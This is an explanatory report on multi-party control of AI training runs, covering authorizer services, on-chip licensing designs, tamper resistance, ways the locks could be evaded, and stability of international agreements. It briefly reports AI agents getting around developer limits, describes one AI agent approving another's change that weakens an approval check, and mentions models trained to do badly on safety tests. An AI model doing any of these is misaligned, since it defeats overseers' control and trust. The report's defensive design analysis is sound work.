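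When a training run spans many owners' machines, it still matters who controls the check. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training models over the internet in which a single authorizer service screens every machine before it joins and verifies that it runs unmodified software. This protects the run from dishonest participants, but it doesn't restrain whoever operates the authorizer unless that person also needs other keyholders' signatures.

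If a developer rents its chips, the strongest arrangement available with current technology is for the cloud provider to act on an independent panel's signatures. If the developer owns its chips, a custodian is better than self-enforcement, mainly because a violation would be harder to hide.

### Keeping AI agents away from the keys

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly got around the limits developers had set for them. Agents that help with research may need to write and submit training jobs, so a developer cannot simply keep them off the cluster. But it can prevent them from signing approvals or changing the software that checks those approvals.

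Private keys should be on physical devices that sign only when a person presses a button. Administrators should manage the approval service from separate accounts and computers, because an agent that works inside an engineer's account may have all of that engineer's permissions.

Code review is a less obvious way to bypass the approval check. In 2025, Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This is sensible for most software, but if an AI reviewer's approval counted for changes to the approval service, one agent could propose a change that weakened the check and another could accept it. At least two people should review every change to the service's code.

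### Delay and cost

A computer can check five signatures in well under a second, so nearly all the delay comes from people. For the root key, which uses a fully physical procedure, ICANN starts planning each ceremony six months ahead, although its policy requires it to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. The minimum attendance in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds up to about 13 people. Leaving the example cluster idle for 30 days while keyholders arranged to meet would waste $144 million in chip costs.

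Training panels should therefore hold ceremonies only to issue or replace keys, and keyholders should sign individual approvals from their own offices. If five keyholders each spent three days on a review at $2,000 a day, the review would cost $30,000, about the same as nine minutes of the cluster's time. Building the approval service would cost more, but ten engineers paid $500,000 each for a year's work would cost $5 million, roughly one day's rent for the chips.

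## Can AI chips refuse to run without enough approvals?

An approval check inside the AI chip would constrain even a data centre's administrators, because an unlicensed chip would not work even if they started a job by hand. Researchers have published several designs for such chips, but none appears to have reached the market. The designs are better at limiting how much a chip computes than at controlling which training run it works on.

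### How a chip checks for permission

Researchers call the basic method offline licensing because a licence can reach the chip by any route, including on a storage device that someone carries into the building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version with six steps.

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and its essential functions are off.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number and sends it out, usually through its owner.
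3. An authorizer who approves the use signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against a built-in public key, and checks that the licence matches the number it issued. If both checks succeed, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The chip issues a different number with each request, so an earlier licence no longer matches.

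A multi-key rule would change step 3. The chip could require valid signatures from three of five keyholders, or the keyholders could produce one threshold signature together. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, might have to sign each licence, because otherwise anyone who stole one regulator's key could unlock every chip that accepted it.

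The chip also needs a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists things it could count, including arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy, and clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss training that used integer arithmetic. Clock cycles are simpler to count, and every AI chip can already track them, but a busy chip does far more training per cycle than an idle one. Two meters would be harder to tamper with than one, because the tamperer would have to make both readings agree.

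Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging.

A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation proposal that would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal. At that speed, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would need about four years for a stage that normally takes two weeks. The owner could still save the model and look for faults, which a sudden stop might prevent.

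### How much should one licence allow?

Suppose the keyholders approve one stage of 5×10²⁵ FLOP on that cluster. Each chip's share is 5×10²⁵ ÷ 100,000 = 5×10²⁰ FLOP. At the rate assumed earlier, 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a chip would use up its share in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

Petrie's 2024 proposal counts clock cycles instead, and his sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence would last 6.8 days, a little less than half the stage. As with chip-hours, the conversion from FLOP to cycles should assume the highest plausible utilization.

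If one licence covered the whole stage, the chips could keep running for almost two weeks after the keyholders changed their minds. Daily licences of about 3.5×10¹⁹ FLOP per chip would let the keyholders stop the run within a day. But a large run needs all its chips at once, so with daily licences, a day-long communications failure could halt the run. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore the connection or carry the messages by hand.

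Restarts are another practical problem, because a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. If one chip in a thousand restarted each day, the cluster would need 100 extra licences a day. Keyholders cannot approve each one personally, so they would have to approve the stage once and let an automatic service issue licences within that stage's limits.

### A firmware update for existing chips

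The 2024 proposal would add licensing to chips companies already own by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features. The chip starts only with firmware that has a valid signature, and it can reject older versions, so its owner could not go back to firmware without the licence check.

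Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the update could be ready within a year. More than two years later, Nvidia does not appear to have adopted it.

This design normally uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names one chip, and the chip accepts only a serial number higher than the last one it used. That suits a data centre with no internet connection, because licences can enter through a one-way link. With random numbers, every chip has to send a message out first, and a security team may worry about what else the message contains.

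With serial numbers, an owner could save up licences and keep training after the authorizers had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests requiring proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more. The chip also needs protected memory to record which licences it has used, and he thinks existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years.

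A more basic problem for a multi-key rule is that the chipmaker controls the firmware. Whoever holds the firmware signing key can issue an update that removes a three-of-five rule. Petrie warns that someone could steal this key or persuade an employee to insert a hidden flaw. Nvidia could override the approval panel unless the panel also had to sign firmware updates.

### Thousands of small locks

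In his 2025 design, Petrie divides the lock among thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across a new chip. Each block issues its own random numbers, checks its own licences and controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data. Without licences, the chip would produce faulty results unless someone disabled most of the blocks without damaging the work they control.

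Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would have other drawbacks too. Designers would have to fit them among the chip's other circuits, and a flaw in a block could stop legitimate work.

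The number of licences is a less obvious problem. If each of 100,000 chips had 10,000 blocks, the cluster would need a billion signatures every time it renewed its allowance. An automatic service could produce them, but then whoever controlled that service could unlock the cluster without the keyholders. The keyholders could instead sign a single fingerprint that combines all the random numbers, and each block would check a short mathematical proof that its own number was included. This would need circuitry that Petrie's published design does not include.

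The public key is part of the block's wiring, so nobody can change it after manufacture. This prevents a chipmaker from quietly replacing the panel, but it also means the panel can't replace a lost key on the chip. Threshold signatures would suit this design better than separate ones. All the blocks would carry a single public key, and when a keyholder left, the others could create new shares of the matching private key. Everyone would have to destroy their old shares, because anyone who collected enough of them could still sign.

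Petrie leaves multi-party approval to future work, but he recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG, the design from the ARIA study, gives the decision to a separate "guarantee processor" in the same protected enclosure as the AI chip. In the strongest version of the design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, so it can monitor more of the work than a simple meter can and block what the rules forbid.

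Petrie and Aarne include a short program for approving changes to those rules. It computes a fingerprint of the proposed update and goes through the signatures one by one. It skips signers who are not on the list and signers it has already counted, so a keyholder who signs three times counts only once. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures.

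The same program could approve a training run if the fingerprint came from the job description. But it counts keys rather than independent people, so it would have accepted all five signatures in the Ronin theft.

An owner might skip an update that adds restrictions. To prevent this, each operating licence can state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. A chip with outdated rules would then stop when its current licence ran out.

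Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside engineers to turn into a guarantee processor, because data travelling between servers passes through it. Amazon already uses its own network cards with Nvidia's systems, so companies can replace this part without redesigning the AI chip. But they would still need close cooperation from the chip designer or the data centre operator. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so the server's owner might more easily feed it false readings.

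The effect on speed is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take 3% of its computing power. Ansari considers it an open question how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip. The 3% estimate covers only encryption, but the guarantee processor also has to inspect the data.

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded security blocks | FlexHEG |
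|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Processors on existing chips | Thousands of circuits on a new chip | A second processor in a protected enclosure |
| What it counts | Clock cycles | Operations in each block | Computation across many chips |
| Who can change the rules | The chipmaker | Nobody, after manufacture | Any k of n keyholders |
| Status | Design using features that the H100 appears to have | Design for future chips | Design, with a prototype that only measures power |

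Ansari sees a trade-off between the two hardware designs. Security blocks benefit from being numerous, but no single protective boundary surrounds them. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but breaking it defeats the whole lock. He favours adapting existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for agreements between countries.

Petrie wrote or co-wrote all three designs, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the approach would work. Better evidence comes from Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock features of Intel processors. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that depend on digital licences. But the licences unlock only certain features, and Intel's customers have much less reason to break the lock than a developer racing to train the most capable model.

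### A chip cannot tell which run it serves

Even a perfect count of a chip's operations reveals little about their purpose. Each chip in a cluster handles a small part of the work, and on its own that part may look like ordinary matrix multiplication, which is used both to train models and to run them.

If the keyholders approve the 5×10²⁵ FLOP stage and every chip receives its allowance, the developer could still use that allowance for fifty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or to train a different model on data the keyholders had never seen. The chips would not prevent this even if they worked correctly, because each one only counts down its allowance and stops when it runs out.

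Chips that serve customers need licences too, and a developer could divert them to training. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre to answer users' requests and 20% to train models, but uses all of it for one training run. That run would get five times the declared computation, and every chip would have a valid licence. A chip licence by itself therefore limits a developer's total computation, but not what the developer uses it for.

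FlexHEG could narrow this gap by controlling which chips work together. Each guarantee processor would encrypt its chip's data so that only chips on an approved list could read it. Before a run, the processors would need an outside authority's permission to communicate with the others on the list. Chips licensed to serve customers could join the training cluster only if the authority approved.

The processors would also have to add up computation across the cluster without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. Petrie and Aarne propose listing each chip's count separately and keeping the highest figure for each. A would then have 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which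 gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

A developer could still hide earlier training by presenting a partly trained model as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose either having an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data or delaying the cluster's use of it. If runs had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and each delay was three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and nine delays, and the delays alone would add 27 months.

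The hardest step is checking that the cluster is running the approved program. A developer could declare every operation in advance, and the guarantee processors could compare the declaration with what the chips did. But in some modern models, the parts used for each piece of data are determined only during processing, so nobody can list every operation beforehand. The processors could instead record operations as they happen. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte of records per second. Over 145 days, the records would total 12.5 petabytes, so the processors would have to summarize them during the run, and nobody has yet shown how to do this for most kinds of rules.

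Even a complete record would not show whether the run was dangerous. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the computation may be identical whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Chips could run automatic tests during training and stop if a model exceeded some limit, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and preventing that is an unsolved research problem.

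Keyholders would therefore still have to judge the run, while the chips enforced its computation budget. The approval service described earlier could convert each signed approval into licences for the chips named in it. A developer who then swapped in another program might not be caught, but would get no more computation from those chips than the keyholders had allowed.

### How soon could such chips exist?

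Multiparty control of training runs is the least mature of these ideas. Ansari found no prototype in April 2026, and none appears to have been announced between then and December. He put on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing in the same "requires R&D" category as off-switches. Engineers can describe how these would work but do not yet have working versions fit for this purpose.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years, so firms that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

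Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make older ones useless for frontier training. With the same starting date, the process would finish between September 2030 and late 2034. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent. The second also assumes that companies keep adding computing power at the recent rate. If growth slowed, older chips without locks would stay useful for longer.

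Modified network cards could be quicker, taking two to four years if they were easy to integrate. Petrie and Aarne had hoped to have FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. By their estimate, a version built into the chips would now miss much of that construction.

Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last. Today a government could reach nearly all advanced AI chips through a few manufacturers, but that would become harder if more countries learned to make them. This is a reason to start the engineering early, even if governments have not decided to use it.

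### Chip legislation and Nvidia's objection

American lawmakers are considering security features for AI chips, though to stop smuggling rather than to control training. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have location verification before companies could export them, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to his office's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*.

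That vote came in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July the bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, though much could still change, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news report posted on the senator's website.

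A late June amendment by Huizenga (2026) takes a slower approach. The government would first assess which mechanisms could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip or gained illegal access to it, then develop incentives for companies to adopt them. Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May. It would reward people who report illegal exports but would not change the chips, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

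As described, none of these measures would prevent a chip from being used to train a model without permission. Location verification could still make licensing easier to add later, because it requires a chip to have a protected identity and respond to requests from an outside authority.

Nvidia objects to building kill switches into chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, an August 2025 post on the company's blog, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and warned that it would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

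Advocates of licensing can answer part of this. In Petrie's embedded design, the chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who took one apart would find no secret that unlocked the others. The chip also has no remote "off" command for a hacker to send. To stop a cluster, an attacker would have to block its licences until the allowance ran out, and a reserve of several days would give the owner time to respond. FlexHEG's designers want its code and hardware open to inspection so that buyers can look for hidden functions. If licences required signatures from three of five keyholders, no single government or company could shut down the chips by refusing to sign.

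O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable controls on chips could also benefit Nvidia commercially, by reducing the need for wider export restrictions and so letting it sell to more countries. Nvidia already limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. Petrie considers that a harder task than licensing because the chip had to detect a particular kind of work.

Reber's point about permanent weaknesses is harder to answer. Nobody could repair a flaw in the wiring of chips already sold, and if every copy of the signing keys were lost, all the chips that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would reduce the damage from a lost key but wouldn't repair faulty wiring. That is a reason to test the first hardware locks on a small number of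 chips before any government requires them across the industry.

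## Could the locks be broken or avoided?

A developer who wants to train without the keyholders' approval can try to break the locks or train somewhere they don't apply. Secretly breaking the locks on tens of thousands of chips would be hard unless one flaw opened them all. Avoiding the locks looks easier for now, because no AI chip on the market appears to have one.

### Three kinds of attacker

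Whether a chip is secure depends on who attacks it, so Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states.

A company seeking an edge would mostly look for software weaknesses or disguise its training as other work. Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle deal with such attacks. Companies are also the easiest attackers to deter by ordinary means, since they have known addresses, employees who might report them, and assets a court can seize.

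A covert project has less to lose. Petrie designed his embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and expert hardware engineers. Ansari expects a project with these resources to physically attack selected chips, but not on an industrial scale.

A state may own the building, employ the guards and run laboratories that can examine or alter a chip's circuits. It may also have agents in the factory that makes the chips. For Petrie, protecting against a state that openly tries to unlock its chips is a more ambitious goal.

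Existing products are only partly reassuring. The research Ansari reviewed in 2026 shows that attackers have repeatedly broken into protected areas inside ordinary processors, and that makers of such products generally don't try to stop skilled attackers who have physical access to the hardware. A RAND Corporation report he cites found a similar gap in Nvidia's H100, whose security features suit customers sharing a cloud but don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

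### The cost of unlocking a whole cluster

One unlocked chip is almost useless for frontier training. At the example cluster's rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a single chip would take about 40,000 years to complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie therefore aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At the same rate, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. A project with $1 billion could not buy 100,000 of them, but it could buy 10,000 and have $75,000 left to spend on unlocking each one, before paying for servers, buildings or electricity.

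States have larger budgets, and researchers are less sure what would stop them. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best protective enclosures, and find the cost of defeating each additional device hard to estimate.

That unknown cost matters. Suppose a specialist costs $200,000 a year and can unlock one chip per working day. Unlocking 100,000 chips would then take 400 person-years and $80 million, far less than the $690 million cost of the example run. At one chip a month, the job would take about 8,300 person-years and $1.7 billion, and would be hard to keep secret. Only tests on real prototypes can show which rate is more realistic.

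This arithmetic would be irrelevant if every chip shared the same flaw. Someone who had the keyholders' private keys, or a back door added at the factory, could unlock a cluster almost as easily as one chip. Ansari considers sabotage of the supply chain the more serious threat from states.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes countering sabotage by having outsiders oversee the factories, assign finished devices to customers at random, and take a sample apart. Examining one device in 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of picking at least one sabotaged device if 1,000 had been sabotaged, and they would almost certainly pick one if 10,000 had been. This works only if the examiners can recognize sabotage. Rival blocs could also each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed.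 Using two processors might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

### Does redundancy favour the defender?

Petrie claims that his design reverses an attacker's usual advantage of needing only one success, because an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's thousands of security blocks.

The claim is convincing for attacks that work on one block at a time. Suppose an attacker's method disables a block 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruins the chip. Disabling 5,000 blocks would then succeed on only 0.7% of chips, so the attacker would ruin about 150 chips for each one unlocked. But redundancy cannot stop a nearly perfect method. One that worked 99.99% of the time would succeed on 61% of chips.

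Adding more blocks also does nothing about common-cause failure. If there is a 5% chance that the blocks' shared design has a fatal flaw, the risk is still 5% with a million blocks. Petrie recognizes this and suggests mixing several designs in each chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one discovery would not open every block. That would help against a mathematical breakthrough, but not against a thief who had all the authorization keys or a saboteur who could alter the whole chip before manufacture.

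Ansari doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors leaves enough room for the defences that smartcards and payment terminals need against physical attack. Even if those defences tripled the size of each block, however, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. More fundamentally, Ansari says nobody has manufactured either this design or FlexHEG and tested it against physical attacks.

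### Seals, inspectors and chips that disable themselves

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two ways to protect hardware from tampering. A tamper-evident device keeps signs that somebody has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive device reacts automatically by erasing its secrets or even destroying itself.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for evidence and inspection rather than an unbreakable chip. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors try to detect cheating. He thinks a lock is good enough against companies and covert groups if breaking it costs more than obeying the rule, and against states if breaking it leaves traces that inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne add that tamper-evident enclosures could be quicker to build, because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism and could use seals and cameras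 like those that monitor nuclear material.

Inspectors are most likely to catch tampering when it affects many chips. If a state had tampered with 10,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 chips, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that had been altered. If the inspector recognized tampering in only half of the altered chips examined, the chance of finding it would still be 92%. If the state had altered just 100 chips, the same inspection would have only about a 5% chance of including one of them.

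Training a frontier model takes more than a hundred chips, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a finished model, and an inspector who discovers this a month later cannot get the copy back. A device that erases its secrets as soon as someone tampers with it offers better protection. In the FlexHEG design described by Petrie and colleagues, tampering would wipe the secrets on the AI chip and the guarantee processor, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

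Automatic responses are harder to engineer. The sensors have to work even when someone cuts the power, which usually requires a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deriving a chip's key from physical measurements of its enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure would make the key unrecoverable even if the chip was off. The enclosure also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and leave room for fast data connections. A false alarm that erased keys might interrupt a run, and one that destroyed chips would cost about $25,000 per chip.

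A sensible design would erase secrets automatically and rely on inspections to catch large-scale tampering. Inspectors would need to visit often, because the 145-day example run could start and finish between annual visits. Seals would offer no protection against a state that expelled the inspectors, but chips that disabled themselves might slow it down.

### Chips without locks

Even if every new chip had a lock, older chips would not. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold each year. If that growth continued, unlocked chips would provide 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. Their share would shrink, but they could do the same amount of computing until they wore out or somebody removed them.

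*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of existing chips, after which manufacturers would recall some of them and add locks. The census could probably find most chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in large data centres. The paper concedes that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre. A government might also claim that missing chips had been lost in transit. The licensing authority could respond by refusing to renew the missing chips' licences, but this would work only if they had locks.

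The study would probably exempt gaming chips, since too few exist for a large secret stockpile and one buyer collecting them would attract attention. This is reasonable for frontier training but less reassuring if a thief wants to continue training a stolen model, which can take far fewer chips.

### Training spread across many sites

A developer could also split a run among sites that are each too small to require registration with a regulator. Newer training methods allow the sites to exchange results over ordinary internet connections.

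*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the hardware for a distributed training run would cost $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million at 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶. The 10²⁵ figure is about three times the cost of training at a single site. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ raises the cost more than 120 times because coordination becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. By the same estimates, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP at one site, which is roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

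The larger figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind that the paper cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds the early results promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters and calls for direct cost comparisons. The paper's estimates also allow up to two years for training, assuming that a treaty has slowed everyone else. By its calculations, at recent rates of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money.

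Secret distributed training is therefore a serious threat to a rule that starts at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and a much weaker threat to one that starts at 10²⁶. According to the paper, monitoring traffic and limiting internet speed would probably be ineffective. It recommends chip registries, limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Distributed training wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips in total, and a registry that covers most chips makes them harder to obtain.

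Locks inside chips would work better against distributed training than a check on a cluster's scheduler. A locked chip needs a licence wherever it is, so a developer would not gain any extra computation by moving it to a small site. To avoid the locks, the developer would have to use unlocked chips.

### Better algorithms and stolen models

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a 2024 estimate that pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years and 4×10²³ in five. If a treaty slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, as the paper assumes, the first tenfold reduction would take nearly six years. The rate may have changed since 2024.

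This also makes unlocked chips more useful over time. Their share of the world's computing power may fall by more than half each year, but an owner who kept up with published methods could train a better model on the same chips every year.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that better algorithms help the largest developers too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use that power to build defences. It concludes that governments need to control only the frontier as it advances. This argument is persuasive for dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that model would be just as harmful even if better ones existed elsewhere, unless the defences were ready in time.

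Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to do the original training run. They have the model the keyholders approved, without the safeguards the keyholders required, and can train it further on unlocked chips. Fine-tuning a model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP would typically take less than 1% as much compute, or 5×10²⁴ FLOP. The keyholders' best chance to prevent theft is before the run, when they can refuse approval until the developer's security is good enough. The weights of frontier models can fill terabytes, which may make copying easier to notice.

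### Handing the lead to competitors

A company that accepts a multi-key rule while its rivals do not may lose its lead to a less careful developer. Delay alone is a weak reason to object, because nine one-day pauses would lengthen the 145-day example run by 6%, which a company three weeks ahead could absorb. A refusal threatens that lead more, because a rival can train the model that the keyholders rejected.

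In the earlier example of five companies that each decided alone, the chance that at least one started a dangerous run was 41%. If one company adopts a three-of-five panel with independent members, the chance falls only to 35%. If all five do, it falls to 4.2%. A company that adopts the rule alone takes on the full burden and removes little of the danger. The objection is therefore strong against binding one company and much weaker against binding all of them. A lone company would still be better protected against thieves and rogue employees.

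A national rule does not cover developers abroad, and a country with its own chip industry could keep making chips without locks. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of China's chipmaking. One describes it as generations behind in key areas, and another reports domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. He also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's chip development. Compulsory foreign locks could have the same effect.

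The few countries that dominate chipmaking lose their leverage around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in his optimistic one. By the earlier estimate, locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which would be too late in the pessimistic scenario.

### Would a state keep to an agreement?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* tests the competitive objection with a model of two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. If both comply, each keeps the present balance of power, valued at 1. If one secretly defects, the other finds out and an unrestricted race follows. The race may end in a catastrophe, worth 0 to both. Otherwise, one state wins and the loser gets 0.

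Let W be the value of winning, c the risk of catastrophe and p the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is worth W × (1 − c) × p on average, and a state should comply if this is less than 1.

The study concludes that an agreement could be stable if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the present balance, the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% and the first defector's chance of winning is at most 74%. The "at most 1.5" and the 74% come from the appendix. The main text has "at least 1.5", which is evidently a misprint, because a bigger prize makes defection more tempting. It also has 75% instead of 74%, which is slightly too high, because defecting would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times as much as the present balance.

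The table applies the same formula to other values. Each entry is the chance of winning above which a state would do better to defect.

| Value of winning | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

The value of winning affects the limit more than a modest risk of catastrophe does. Raising the risk from zero to 10% moves the limit only from 67% to 74%, while then raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it to 56%. The study uses 1.5 as a compromise, but acknowledges that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times the present balance if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. A government that saw AI as a route to lasting dominance might well use a figure in that range.

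The appendix also gives a mistaken shortcut, that complying is always better when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, where W is the value of winning. The formula actually gives 1 − 1/W, so if W is 3, the risk has to exceed 67%, not 33%.

The study acknowledges that it may overstate the agreement's stability by treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If losing were worth half as much as the present balance, the 74% limit would fall to 61%. States may also start from unequal positions. Unless the other side offered concessions, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer an equal agreement only if it saw a risk of at least about 17%.

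Mistrust can undo even an agreement that passes the test. Suppose the first state to defect would win 70% of the time, and each state would have an even chance if both defected at once. With the study's other values, a state would do better to defect if it thought there was more than a 17% chance that its rival was about to defect. If quick detection reduced the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, that threshold would rise to 79%. Fast, reliable inspection may therefore do more for stability than a slightly stronger lock.

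The study reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A state that cheats by unlocking its own chips gains a larger lead under an agreement that relies on locks than a cheater would under one that relies on verification, because its rival's chips remain locked. Under verification, a rival that detects cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. However, verification alone leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a breakdown of the agreement could lead to a very fast and dangerous race.

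A multi-key agreement between states would need to deal with that imbalance in advance. If any three of five states could approve a run, four could still authorize one another's training after the fifth cheated. If two blocs both had to sign, the honest bloc would need the cheater's signature to unlock its own chips.
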